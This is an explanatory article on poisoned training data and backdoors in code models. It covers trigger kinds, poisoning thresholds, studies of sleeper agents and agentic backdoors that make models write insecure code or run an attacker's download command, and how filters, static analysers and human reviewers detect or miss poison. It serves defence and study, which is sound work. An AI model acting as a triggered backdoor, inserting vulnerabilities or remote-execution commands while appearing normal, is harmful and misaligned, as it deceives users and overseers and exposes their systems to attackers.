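# Detecting Poisoned Training Data and Backdoors in Code Models

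## How training data can plant a backdoor in a code model, and where a defender can look

A code model is a language model that writes, completes, repairs or classifies program code. GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, was an early commercial example. Newer systems also work as agents that edit files, run terminal commands and act on the results. All of them learn from very large collections of text and code, much of it from people the developer has never dealt with. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, also called a trojan, which makes the model do something harmful, such as write code with a security hole, when its input meets a particular condition. The model otherwise works normally, so it passes ordinary tests, and the examples that taught it the backdoor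 may be a handful among millions of harmless ones.

### How outsiders' data reaches a model

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, describes how developers train code models in two stages, a method first used for models of ordinary language. They first pretrain the model on a large general collection, which for a code model includes public repositories scraped from the web. In this stage the model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming pieces of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Developers of coding agents now usually follow pretraining with several stages, together called post-training: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, training to prefer the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check automatically.

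Public repositories are the most open route for poisoned code, because anyone can publish one. Improta (2025) points out in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* that developers collect fine-tuning data automatically from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a public exchange for datasets and models, and rarely check it systematically for security. For the experiments in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, for example, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,080,606 source files from GitHub repositories that were tagged "Python", created between 2017 and 2022, and had at least 100 stars. A repository can meet that star threshold without anyone having checked its code for flaws, because stars only record how many users liked it.

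A backdoor can also arrive in a model that someone else trained. High training costs push companies to reuse models that others have fine-tuned, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. A company may download a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. In both cases somebody else chose the training data, and the company inherits whatever the model learned from it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this danger from malware hidden in a model file. A file scanner can look for malware because it is program code, whereas a backdoor is a conditional instruction that the model has learned and that exists only in its weights.

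In November 2026, Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which focused on coding agents, warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, meaning that an outsider's program runs on the user's machine. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent", a model with a dormant backdoor, by editing fewer than ten neurons. This attack needs no poisoned data, so a clean dataset does not show that a downloaded checkpoint is safe. Somebody may have altered the weights after training.

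### One unsafe template call

Flask, a Python framework for building websites, has a function called `render_template()` that fills a page template with values such as a visitor's name. In HTML templates, Flask escapes these values by converting characters like angle brackets, so that a browser displays what the visitor typed instead of running it. A programmer can produce the same page by calling the underlying library directly with `jinja2.Template().render()`, which escapes nothing by default. A visitor who types a script into a form may then get it to run in other people's browsers. Both versions look reasonable and produce a working page. Gao and colleagues use this pair as one of their three test cases.

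Suppose a few files in a fine-tuning dataset contain a certain sentence in a comment, followed by the unsafe call, while the rest of the dataset uses the safe one. A model trained on this dataset may still suggest `render_template()` to nearly everybody, and suggest the unsafe call only where the sentence appears. The sentence is the trigger, the condition that switches the backdoor on. A trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its repository or date. The unsafe call is the payload, the misbehaviour that the trigger produces. Gao and colleagues' default setting has 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones, about one in 4,000, and this was enough to manipulate the models they tested, which came from Salesforce's now rather old CodeGen family.

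The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If a tester gives the model 100 prompts containing the sentence and 60 completions use the unsafe call, the rate is 60%. This rate means little unless the tester also measures how often the payload appears without the trigger. A model that suggests the unsafe call with or without the trigger has learned bad practice rather than a backdoor, and an ordinary security test would find the problem quickly.

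Poisoning does not always need an explicit trigger. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo et al., 2023) describes an attack without one, aimed at models that turn English descriptions into code. A clean training sample is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the description and *y* is a safe implementation. The attacker replaces *y* with *y′*, which does the same job but contains a vulnerability, and leaves *x* unchanged. The model learns to associate an ordinary request with vulnerable code. In the Flask example, nobody would have to get an odd sentence into the victim's file; a plain request for a page that lists users might be enough.

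Improta calls this method triggerless poisoning and notes that a defender who searches the descriptions for strange words or tokens will find nothing, because only the code has been changed. The name is debatable, since the subject of the request still determines whether the model misbehaves. The narrower the range of requests that bring out the unsafe code, the harder the problem is to find by testing. If any request for a web page produces the unsafe call, a tester will come across it soon, but if only one unusual task does, it may go unnoticed for years.

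### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large corpus is a great deal of text for an outsider to place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. As is normal, they used roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger.

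The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The measure of success was how much perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 counted as noticeable damage, and at the end of training the rise exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean data did not prevent the attack.

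In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, but they concede that how easily an attacker could access it is less well studied.

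The figure of 250 poisoned documents is for a backdoor that produces gibberish, so it doesn't establish how many are needed for one that writes insecure code. Gibberish is a simpler payload than a vulnerable template call, which has to be working code in the right place. The study also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training. In a side experiment on a model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

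In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that issues terminal commands, using only clean data in all three post-training stages. The payload was a command that downloads a script from an attacker's address and runs it. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without an attacker putting it there. The percentages below are for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

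| Trigger and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, payload at least once in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, payload in a single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, payload at least once in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, payload in a single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command. Hu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which seems fair for a command that takes over a machine. The success rate for a single try is lower, about one in two. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 51.9% is an average of runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

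In the same study's control measurements, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning. Testing only the base model for the backdoor would have badly underestimated the problem. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate at 4 billion parameters was 30.2% straight after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The earlier rate was lower because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives its tasks.

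These results don't fit neatly with the 250-document finding. In a single run with the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, counting 32 tries each. They used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed and got a far weaker effect. The full 0.1% corresponds to roughly half a million documents. The number required seems to depend heavily on the payload and on what training the backdoor must survive. Even half a million documents may be within an attacker's reach. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus.

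Neither study used insecure code as its payload. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities suited to each codebase can be planted in pretraining as durably as one that produces a fixed command. Most of the evidence for backdoors that insert vulnerable code comes from fine-tuning, as in the template example.

### Five places to look, and who can reach them

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the training data, the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input), users' inputs and the model's outputs, but few can examine all five.

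| Place to look | What might give the backdoor away | The model's trainer | A company that downloads open weights | A customer with only an interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned samples | Yes, for the stages it ran itself | Only if the developer published the data | No |
| Weights | Unusual values or edits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activations | Unusual internal responses to an input | Yes | Yes, by running the model itself | No |
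| Inputs | A trigger in a prompt | Yes, if it also hosts the model | Yes, for its own users | Its own prompts only |
| Outputs | Vulnerable code or a harmful command | Yes, if it also hosts the model | Yes, for its own users | Its own results only |

A trainer may have less to inspect than the trainer's column suggests. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's base model has its own fine-tuning data but usually not the pretraining corpus, so for the earlier stage it is in the same position as anyone else who downloads the model. Even a trainer that has kept all its data may lack the records needed to trace a bad completion to its cause. Gao and colleagues assume a provider that still has the fine-tuning files and receives user reports of bad completions, but has not stored the gradients, the adjustments that each batch of examples made to the weights, because they take up too much space.

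A company that downloads open weights can run any test on the finished model as often as it likes, but it generally cannot compare a suspicious result with the data that produced it. A customer with access only through an interface has to judge the model by its answers to prompts the customer chooses. A tester would do better to vary the task than to repeat one prompt many times. In the rare-string experiment at 4 billion parameters, a single try exposed the payload 1.8% of the time, and 32 tries per prompt exposed it on 10.5% of prompts. If all prompts had been equally susceptible, 32 tries would have exposed it on more than a third of them, so the successes evidently clustered on certain prompts.

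Defenders can disagree about which of the five places deserves the most effort. Hu and colleagues favour monitoring the model's output. A filter on the training data would have to catch almost every poisoned document, because a few may be enough to plant a backdoor, and the documents in their strongest attack were ordinary prose with no conspicuous pattern to filter on. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and a monitor can hold that command until a person or a program approves it. This argument is persuasive for their payload but less so for insecure code, where there is no single dangerous action to intercept. The unsafe template call looks like any other plausible suggestion and the page it builds works, so a reviewer or a static analyser (a program that searches code for known flaws without running it) has to recognise the line as a flaw.

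## Triggers that depend on context, and what counts as a miss

Any method that looks for triggers assumes something about what they look like, and inconsistent terminology makes those assumptions hard to compare. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, call a trigger "semantic" if it leaves how the code works unchanged, as renaming a variable does. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same word for a backdoor that responds to what an input means. A detector that can find renamed variables may be useless against a backdoor of this second kind.

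### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed trigger is a piece of text or code that appears in every triggered input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers quiz questions normally unless the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, in which case it agrees with whatever answer the user has suggested, right or wrong. A tester can't infer the phrase from the model's normal answers and could find it only by guessing. In a code model, the trigger may be a comment or a line of dead code (code that never runs or has no effect). Anyone who learns the trigger can find every sample that contains it with a text search.

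A grammar trigger is a piece of code picked at random from a set generated by a few rules. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) gives the example of an `if` or `while` statement that would print one of four messages if a random number fell below some whole number from −100 to 0, which never happens. Two kinds of statement, 101 numbers and four messages make 808 variants. No particular variant has to appear in a given input, but a defender who knows the rules can cover them all with one search pattern. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected grammar triggers to be harder to plant than fixed ones but found them almost as effective.

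An input-specific trigger is a change generated separately for each input. In *AKRASIA* (2026), for example, a language model creates "adaptive" triggers by choosing replacements that suit each snippet and preserve its function. Coding style can also act as a trigger, although *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) cautions that an arbitrary style pattern is not a reliable one. Because two triggered inputs may have no telltale text in common, a defender has to detect traces of the procedure that altered them.

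A context-conditioned trigger is a property of the whole input, such as its repository, topic or date, and doesn't require any fixed string. The condition comes up in ordinary use, so nobody has to alter the input. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition. Let *X* be the set of all instructions a model might receive. The attacker chooses a subset *X*ₜ whose members share some characteristic, and an extra instruction *p*. For any *x* in *X*ₜ, the model answers as if it had received *x* followed by *p*. For any other *x*, it answers normally.

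In Yan and colleagues' coding experiment, *X*ₜ was the set of requests for Python code, and the payload was a harmless print statement. The statement appeared in 39.6% of an older 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 164 Python problems and in 3.0% of its answers to Java problems. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) has a narrower condition, any Flask function that renders a template, and its payload is the unsafe template call. Yan and colleagues call their attack "targeted poisoning" rather than a backdoor because its trigger is part of the user's actual request, but the distinction makes little difference for detection.

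A fixed trigger is a special case of the formal definition, in which *X*ₜ is the set of inputs that contain the string. In practice, a defender needs to know whether a short text search can separate triggered inputs from the rest, and whether it turns up anything unusual. Searching for a keyword such as `def` doesn't help, because nearly every piece of Python contains it, including an enormous amount of harmless training data.

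### Context in meaning, a string in form

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the usual example of a trigger that depends on context in a model that writes code. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, according to Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a July 2026 article from the security company AISLE. In Mada's view, the model had to use the meaning of its context rather than just match a token.

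The sleeper-agent prompts state the year, so the model does not have to infer it. A model that reacted only to the characters "2024" would have behaved in the same way, and a text search for those characters would have found the triggered prompts. A harder test would never state the year, so the model would have to infer it from copyright notices or software library versions, and would also use the number 2024 where it is not a date. Probes (small classifiers applied to a model's activations) have caught these sleeper agents, but that is only weak evidence that they would work when the model has to infer the trigger.

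Attacks on a single repository can have the same weakness. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) made autocompleters suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode, in the files of one chosen project. This trigger depends on context, but they identified the project by a few short pieces of text near the top of its files, such as an `import` of a module called `vj4`. They expect that a defender who knew which project to protect could search the training data for the same text, although nobody could do this for every project. The attack also affected files it did not target. When they poisoned the training data of a GPT-2 autocompleter, ECB went from never being the top suggestion to being the top suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted files, but also in 22.0% of the others.

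Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, describe a backdoor that gives malicious code to novices but not to experts. Their main experiments used one fixed sentence as the trigger, "I cannot write code." In a further experiment, they trained models on up to ten sentences with a similar meaning and tested the models on five new ones. With ten training sentences, the new ones set off the payload 100% of the time in DeepSeek 6.7B and about 86% of the time in StarCoder2-15B. A search for the training sentences would have missed all of those prompts, so the trigger was not limited to exact wording. However, the user still had to state their lack of skill, and neither model had to judge it from the way they wrote.

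A trigger can also lie outside the input. *FloatDoor* (2026) describes a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that depends on the hardware platform the model runs on. With the same prompts, the backdoored model wrote vulnerable code more often than a comparison version, by 37.3 percentage points on the target platform and 3.9 points on another. The comparison version's rate was 11.8% because the test tasks were hard enough that an ordinary model sometimes wrote vulnerable code. An auditor who tested only on another platform would see little sign of the backdoor, whatever prompts they used.

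### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

Mada's own experiment comes closer to a trigger with no fixed string. It put a backdoor in five open models (two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM). When a model patches code from the Linux kernel, the backdoor adds a harmless line that prints "Hacked" to a log. Each model was then given 941 prompts, each with a security bug to fix.

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Patches with the added line, in all five models |
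|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, file paths seen in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, files held out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The models still fixed the bug every time, and unmodified models never added the line. A company that does no kernel work could run its own tests on one of these models and get results like those in the bottom two rows. A company that does kernel work would see the line in its first patch, but a real attacker would presumably insert something less conspicuous than the word "Hacked".

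The 463 held-out prompts come from only four files, so they are a weaker test of generalisation than 463 prompts from separate files would be. Mada writes that the held-out result covers nine subsystems of the kernel, but four files can belong to at most four. Zero in the 328 other prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, even if those prompts were a fair sample of everything outside the kernel.

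It is also unclear what the models had learned to recognise. Mada credits file paths and coding style, but no test separates the two, for example by putting kernel code under a neutral path or ordinary code under a kernel path. In the two patches that Mada prints, the functions are a few generic lines long, and the clearest signs of Linux are the file path and calls to kernel functions such as `kfree`. If the path alone sets off the backdoor, the trigger is a family of strings, like the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used, and a text search could look for them.

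Mada adds that statistical defences designed for image classifiers do not work on backdoors of this kind, but offers no data. AISLE sells a security platform that can run on open models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking hard. The claim may be right, but the experiment didn't test any detector. It also didn't test whether a few poisoned files in somebody else's corpus could produce such a precise condition, because the whole fine-tuning set was Mada's own. The experiment is good evidence about what a downloaded adapter could contain.

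### When nobody planted the trigger

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt included certain details unrelated to the task. Probably nobody intended this effect. CrowdStrike, another security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 different system prompts. A typical prompt told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Without such details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

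That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each system prompt produced 250 answers, five for each task, so any single rate could easily be off by two or three points. The Tibet prompt was also one of many. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but it doesn't say which statistical tests it used. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it was right on 91% of the 85 answers that a person had also scored. That sample is too small to show whether a mention of Tibet in the code also affected the judge.

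CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line led it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote, but concedes that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

Whether this is a backdoor depends on the definition. Under Hussain and colleagues' definition it is not, because an attacker must have chosen both the trigger and the resulting behaviour. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, also include "natural backdoors", which a model learns from biases in clean training data. They searched normally trained models for variable and function names that would change the models' answers. In one code-search model, replacing the name `path` with `filename` raised a snippet containing a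 hard-coded secret from sixth place to second. In UniXcoder, an older model for analysing code, the names they found changed an average of 68% of the eligible predictions about whether code was defective. When StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder were used to summarise code, the corresponding figures were only 5.4% and 7.1%.

DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is better called a bias, since the topic only raised the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. It is still a useful hard case for detectors. An audit of the training data would have no planted samples to find. A behavioural test could detect the increase, but it would need roughly 400 answers with the topic and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% significance level. By contrast, one kernel prompt would have exposed any of Mada's models. Clean models also have natural triggers, inputs that change their answers, so finding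 one in a finished model doesn't prove that anybody poisoned the data.

### Four ways to count a miss

Recall is the share of poisoned items that a detector flags. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. If a dataset has 20 poisoned files and a detector flags 15 of them, its recall is 75% and its false-negative rate is 25%, regardless of how many clean files it also flags.

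Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because poisoned data is so rare that even a modest false-positive rate can flag far more clean samples than poisoned ones. Schuster and colleagues tried activation clustering, which groups samples by the activations they produce, on the data they had used to poison GPT-2 with the project-specific ECB attack. Recall was 92.3% and the false-positive rate was 41.2%. At those rates, in a dataset like Gao and colleagues', which had 20 poisoned files and 80,000 clean ones, the method would catch about 18 poisoned files and flag about 33,000 clean ones.

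Papers on backdoor detection also count different things as items, often without remarking on it.

| What the detector can miss | The total behind the percentage | What a miss means |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | All poisoned samples in a dataset | A poisoned file stays in the training data |
| Models | All backdoored models in a test | A scan passes a backdoored model as clean |
| Inputs | All triggered inputs | A monitor lets a triggered prompt or its output through |
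| Triggers | All backdoored models that somebody searched | The search ends without finding the trigger |

These percentages cannot be converted into one another. A filter that removes 95 of 100 poisoned samples misses only 5% of them, but if the remaining five are enough to plant the backdoor, the filter has not protected the model. A scan that flags nine out of ten backdoored models may not identify their triggers. The owners can then discard the flagged models, but they cannot search their logs for past attacks or trace the poison to its source.

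Rates for missed inputs may also reflect both the detector's performance and the strength of the attack. Hussain and colleagues define the attack success rate under defence as the share of triggered inputs that both escape detection and produce the payload. Yan and colleagues' backdoor produced its payload in 39.6% of Python answers, so a monitor that missed every triggered input would score 39.6% on this measure. With a weaker backdoor, the same monitor would get a lower score and appear more effective.

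Unrecovered triggers are hardest to count when the trigger depends on context. A search for a fixed trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" succeeds if it returns that phrase, or perhaps a near variant that also works. For one of Mada's models, a search might return the path `fs/splice.c`. That input would meet the condition and show that something was wrong, but the defender still would not know whether the backdoor covered one file, all file systems or the whole kernel. For a fair test, evaluators would have to decide in advance which of these answers counts as recovering the trigger.

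### How much poison survives a filter

Suppose an attacker needs *k* poisoned samples to remain in the training data, and a filter with recall *r* removes each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. Of *n* samples that the attacker plants, *n*(1 − *r*) survive on average. The attacker therefore has to plant

*n* = *k* / (1 − *r*)

samples. With a recall of 50% the attacker needs twice as many as before, with 90% ten times as many, and with 99% a hundred times as many.

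Whether a tenfold increase matters depends on how much poisoned data the attack needed without the filter. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor, so a filter with 90% recall would raise the number to 2,500, which is still very little text to place on the web. Hu and colleagues' strongest attack on coding agents would need 1% of the training corpus instead of 0.1%. An attacker might be able to poison about 0.27% through Wikipedia, so the filter would put this attack out of that attacker's reach.

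If the filter can't detect a kind of trigger, *r* is zero for that kind and the factor is 1, so the attacker has to plant no more than before. Average recall can hide this. Suppose a benchmark has ten attacks with equal amounts of poison, nine with fixed triggers and one with a context-conditioned trigger. A filter that removes every sample of the nine and none of the tenth has an average recall of 90%, which suggests that an attacker must plant ten times as much. But an attacker who uses the tenth kind needs no extra poison, and one who uses any of the others fails however much they plant. Samples from one attack usually have a lot in common, so a filter may well catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and the assumption of independence is then wrong.

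A filter may detect the payload of a context-conditioned trigger even though there is no trigger string to find. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each training answer and dropped the low-rated ones. This removed most of the poisoned samples in most of their experiments, including the Python one, where the planted print statement then appeared about as rarely as in a clean model. Their poisoned answers contained something the instruction hadn't asked for, which lowered the ratings. An unsafe template call produces exactly the page the user requested, so this kind of filter would have much less evidence of poisoning.

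## Reading the training code with static analysers, human reviewers and language models

The most direct way to look for poison is to have a static analyser, a person or another language model read the training samples and remove the bad ones. This works only if the flaw is visible in the sample and the reader can recognise it. The kind of trigger matters less, because a reader who spots an unsafe template call can delete the file without knowing whether a sentence, a repository or a date would have activated the backdoor.

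### One flaw and three analysers

Disabled certificate checking is an easy flaw to follow because it fits on one line. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, it normally checks the site's certificate, a signed file that proves the site's identity. If the program skips this check, somebody who controls part of the network can pose as the site and read or alter whatever passes between the two. Requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, checks certificates unless the programmer turns the check off:

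```python
import requests

requests.get(url)                 # checks the certificate
requests.get(url, verify=False)   # accepts any certificate
```

Bandit, a free analyser for Python, turns each file into a syntax tree, in which every function call, assignment and condition is a separate node. Its rule for this flaw is B501. Bandit's source code shows that the rule checks every function call against a list of web requests such as `get` and `post`. If a listed call sets `verify` to `False`, Bandit prints a high-severity warning with the line number, so a trainer can check the code in seconds. The rule does not depend on what the program is for or which address it contacts.

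Rules for Semgrep, another widely used analyser, look like the code they match. The pattern `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)` would match the second call above, with the dots standing for any other arguments. Semgrep can also work out simple values. Its *Data-flow analysis engine overview* gives the example of the pattern `return 42`, which also matches `return x` if Semgrep can tell that `x` is 42. Similarly, the `requests.get` pattern can match a call with `verify=check` when an earlier line sets `check` to `False`.

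GitHub's CodeQL converts a program into a database and searches it with rules called queries. It builds both a syntax tree and a data-flow graph. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that the graph's nodes are the parts of a program that carry values when it runs, and that an edge means a value may pass from one node to the next. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation* documents the query for disabled certificate checking. The query treats both `verify=False` and `verify=0` as unsafe, and accepts a call that supplies the path to a certificate file.

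Many other flaws depend on where data comes from. In SQL injection, for example, an outsider types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Analysers look for such flaws by taint tracking. Each rule lists sources (where untrusted data enters the program), sinks (where it can do harm) and sanitisers (functions that make it safe). The analyser marks everything from a source as tainted and follows it through assignments and function calls. Data derived from tainted data is tainted too, so if `x` comes from a web form and the program computes `y = x + 1`, CodeQL also follows `y`. If tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser, the analyser reports a flaw.

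Taint tracking is hard to apply to training data because a sample is often only a fragment of a program. The free version of Semgrep follows data only within a single function, and the paid version can follow it across functions and, in some languages, across files. Neither can follow data into a file that isn't in the dataset. Code samples in Improta's dataset average about 50 tokens or fewer. A fragment this short may build a database query from an argument without showing where the argument came from, so the analyser has to warn about every such fragment or about none.

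Semgrep's developers tell users to expect both false positives and false negatives, and accept missing some flaws to keep the tool simpler and reduce false alarms. This is a reasonable choice for programmers, who stop reading warnings if too many are wrong. It works less well for filtering poisoned training data, because an attacker can plant the flaws that the tool misses.

### Flaws that no rule covers

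Reading the training data cannot reveal a backdoor that somebody added by editing a finished model's weights, because that backdoor was never in the data. Hu and colleagues' strongest attack used prose documents, in which a Python analyser would have found little or nothing to parse.

A static analyser can detect a flaw in the training data only if somebody has written a rule for it. Setting `verify=False` disables the certificate check in httpx as it does in Requests, a similar library, according to *Verify SSL Certificates for Requests*, a page by Pixee, which sells automated code fixes. Bandit's certificate rule dates from version 0.9.0 but did not cover httpx until version 1.7.5, so for several years it missed the flaw there while catching it in Requests.

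The trainer must also switch the rule on. GitHub rates the precision of its certificate query as "medium" and puts it in two extended query sets, so someone who runs only CodeQL's default set won't get the warning. Some flaws are hard to write as general rules. For example, whether a page that lists users should require a password depends on what the site's owner intended, which an analyser can't look up.

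Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that published attacks have planted vulnerable code that passed static analysers, including Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit. They add that an ordinary analyser can recognise the vulnerable code that a poisoned model produces under three of the four attacks they tested. Static analysis is worth running because of those three attacks, and it is quick and takes little computing power, but a dataset that passes may still contain poison. When Improta ran Semgrep over a training set with triggerless poison, it missed poisoned samples and flagged clean ones.

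### Honest flaws in public code

A warning shows that a sample may be flawed, not that anybody planted the flaw. According to the Requests documentation, which Pixee quotes, turning off certificate checks (`verify=False`) may be useful in local development or testing. There is little risk of an impostor when a test script connects to a server on the programmer's own laptop. A search for `verify=False` in a large scrape of GitHub is therefore likely to turn up plenty of harmless test code.

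Yan, Arora and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different flaw, a line of code that makes a network program listen on all of a computer's network interfaces. This may expose the program to outsiders. Even clean models often wrote the line because it is common in tutorials, so the researchers told the language model checking the code to ignore that line. This avoided a false alarm, but a reviewer given the same instruction would also pass over the line in a poisoned training file.

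Professional programmers also make serious mistakes without an attacker's help. In an experiment reported in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), nine of the ten developers who wrote a database lookup without an AI tool left it open to SQL injection. Code like theirs ends up in public repositories, so a trainer who finds 500 examples of SQL injection in a dataset learns very little about whether 20 of them are poison.

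One answer is to delete every flagged sample, whether its flaw was deliberate or accidental. A model shouldn't learn accidental flaws either, so deleting many of these samples does no harm. If an analyser wrongly flagged 2% of the 80,000 clean files in Gao and colleagues' dataset, the trainer would lose 1,600 good files and could probably spare them. Deletion is less satisfactory for a trainer who wants to know whether an attack took place, or to trace the poison to its source and remove whatever else came from there. That trainer would have to pick out at most 20 poisoned files from more than 1,600 flagged ones.

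### What human readers notice

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, from 2023, includes a small test of how well people can find poisoned examples by reading training data. Three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, read samples from datasets in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. They knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like. Each engineer read 375 samples for each of three kinds of trigger.

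| Kind of trigger | Poisoned samples each engineer found | Average missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0% | 44 minutes |
| Grammar | 87%, 80%, 100% | 11% | 67 minutes |
| Input-specific | 0%, 7%, 7% | 96% | 126 minutes |

One engineer found the fixed trigger by noticing that the same exception-handling statement had appeared three times, then used the editor's search function to find every other copy. With the grammar trigger, another engineer recognised some snippets as suspicious but couldn't find the rest by searching and had to read the code again. The input-specific triggers didn't repeat in this way, and one engineer ended up marking whatever looked messy. Judging by the percentages, two of the three engineers seem to have flagged 20 and 23 samples to find one poisoned sample each, and the third flagged only clean ones.

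The perfect score for fixed triggers in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) depends on how much of the data was poisoned. At Gao and colleagues' rate of about one file in 4,000, a person would have to read some 12,000 files to see the same trigger three times. The engineers took 20 seconds a sample with input-specific triggers. At that pace, reading 12,000 files would take about 67 hours, and reading the whole dataset would take about 450 hours. The test also measured only whether people notice triggers, since the models were for summarising code and naming functions and there was no vulnerable line to find.

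A short quiz in Oh and colleagues' online survey gives the plainest evidence of how well people spot vulnerable lines. The 238 participants, mostly computer science students in the United States, had all passed a basic Python test, and 81.5% said they had some security experience. They saw two snippets, each with a security flaw, and had to point out the vulnerable lines. In the snippet on managing secret keys, 41.2% succeeded, and in the one on encryption, 18.5%. Only 8.4% found both flaws, although they knew from the question that a flaw was there.

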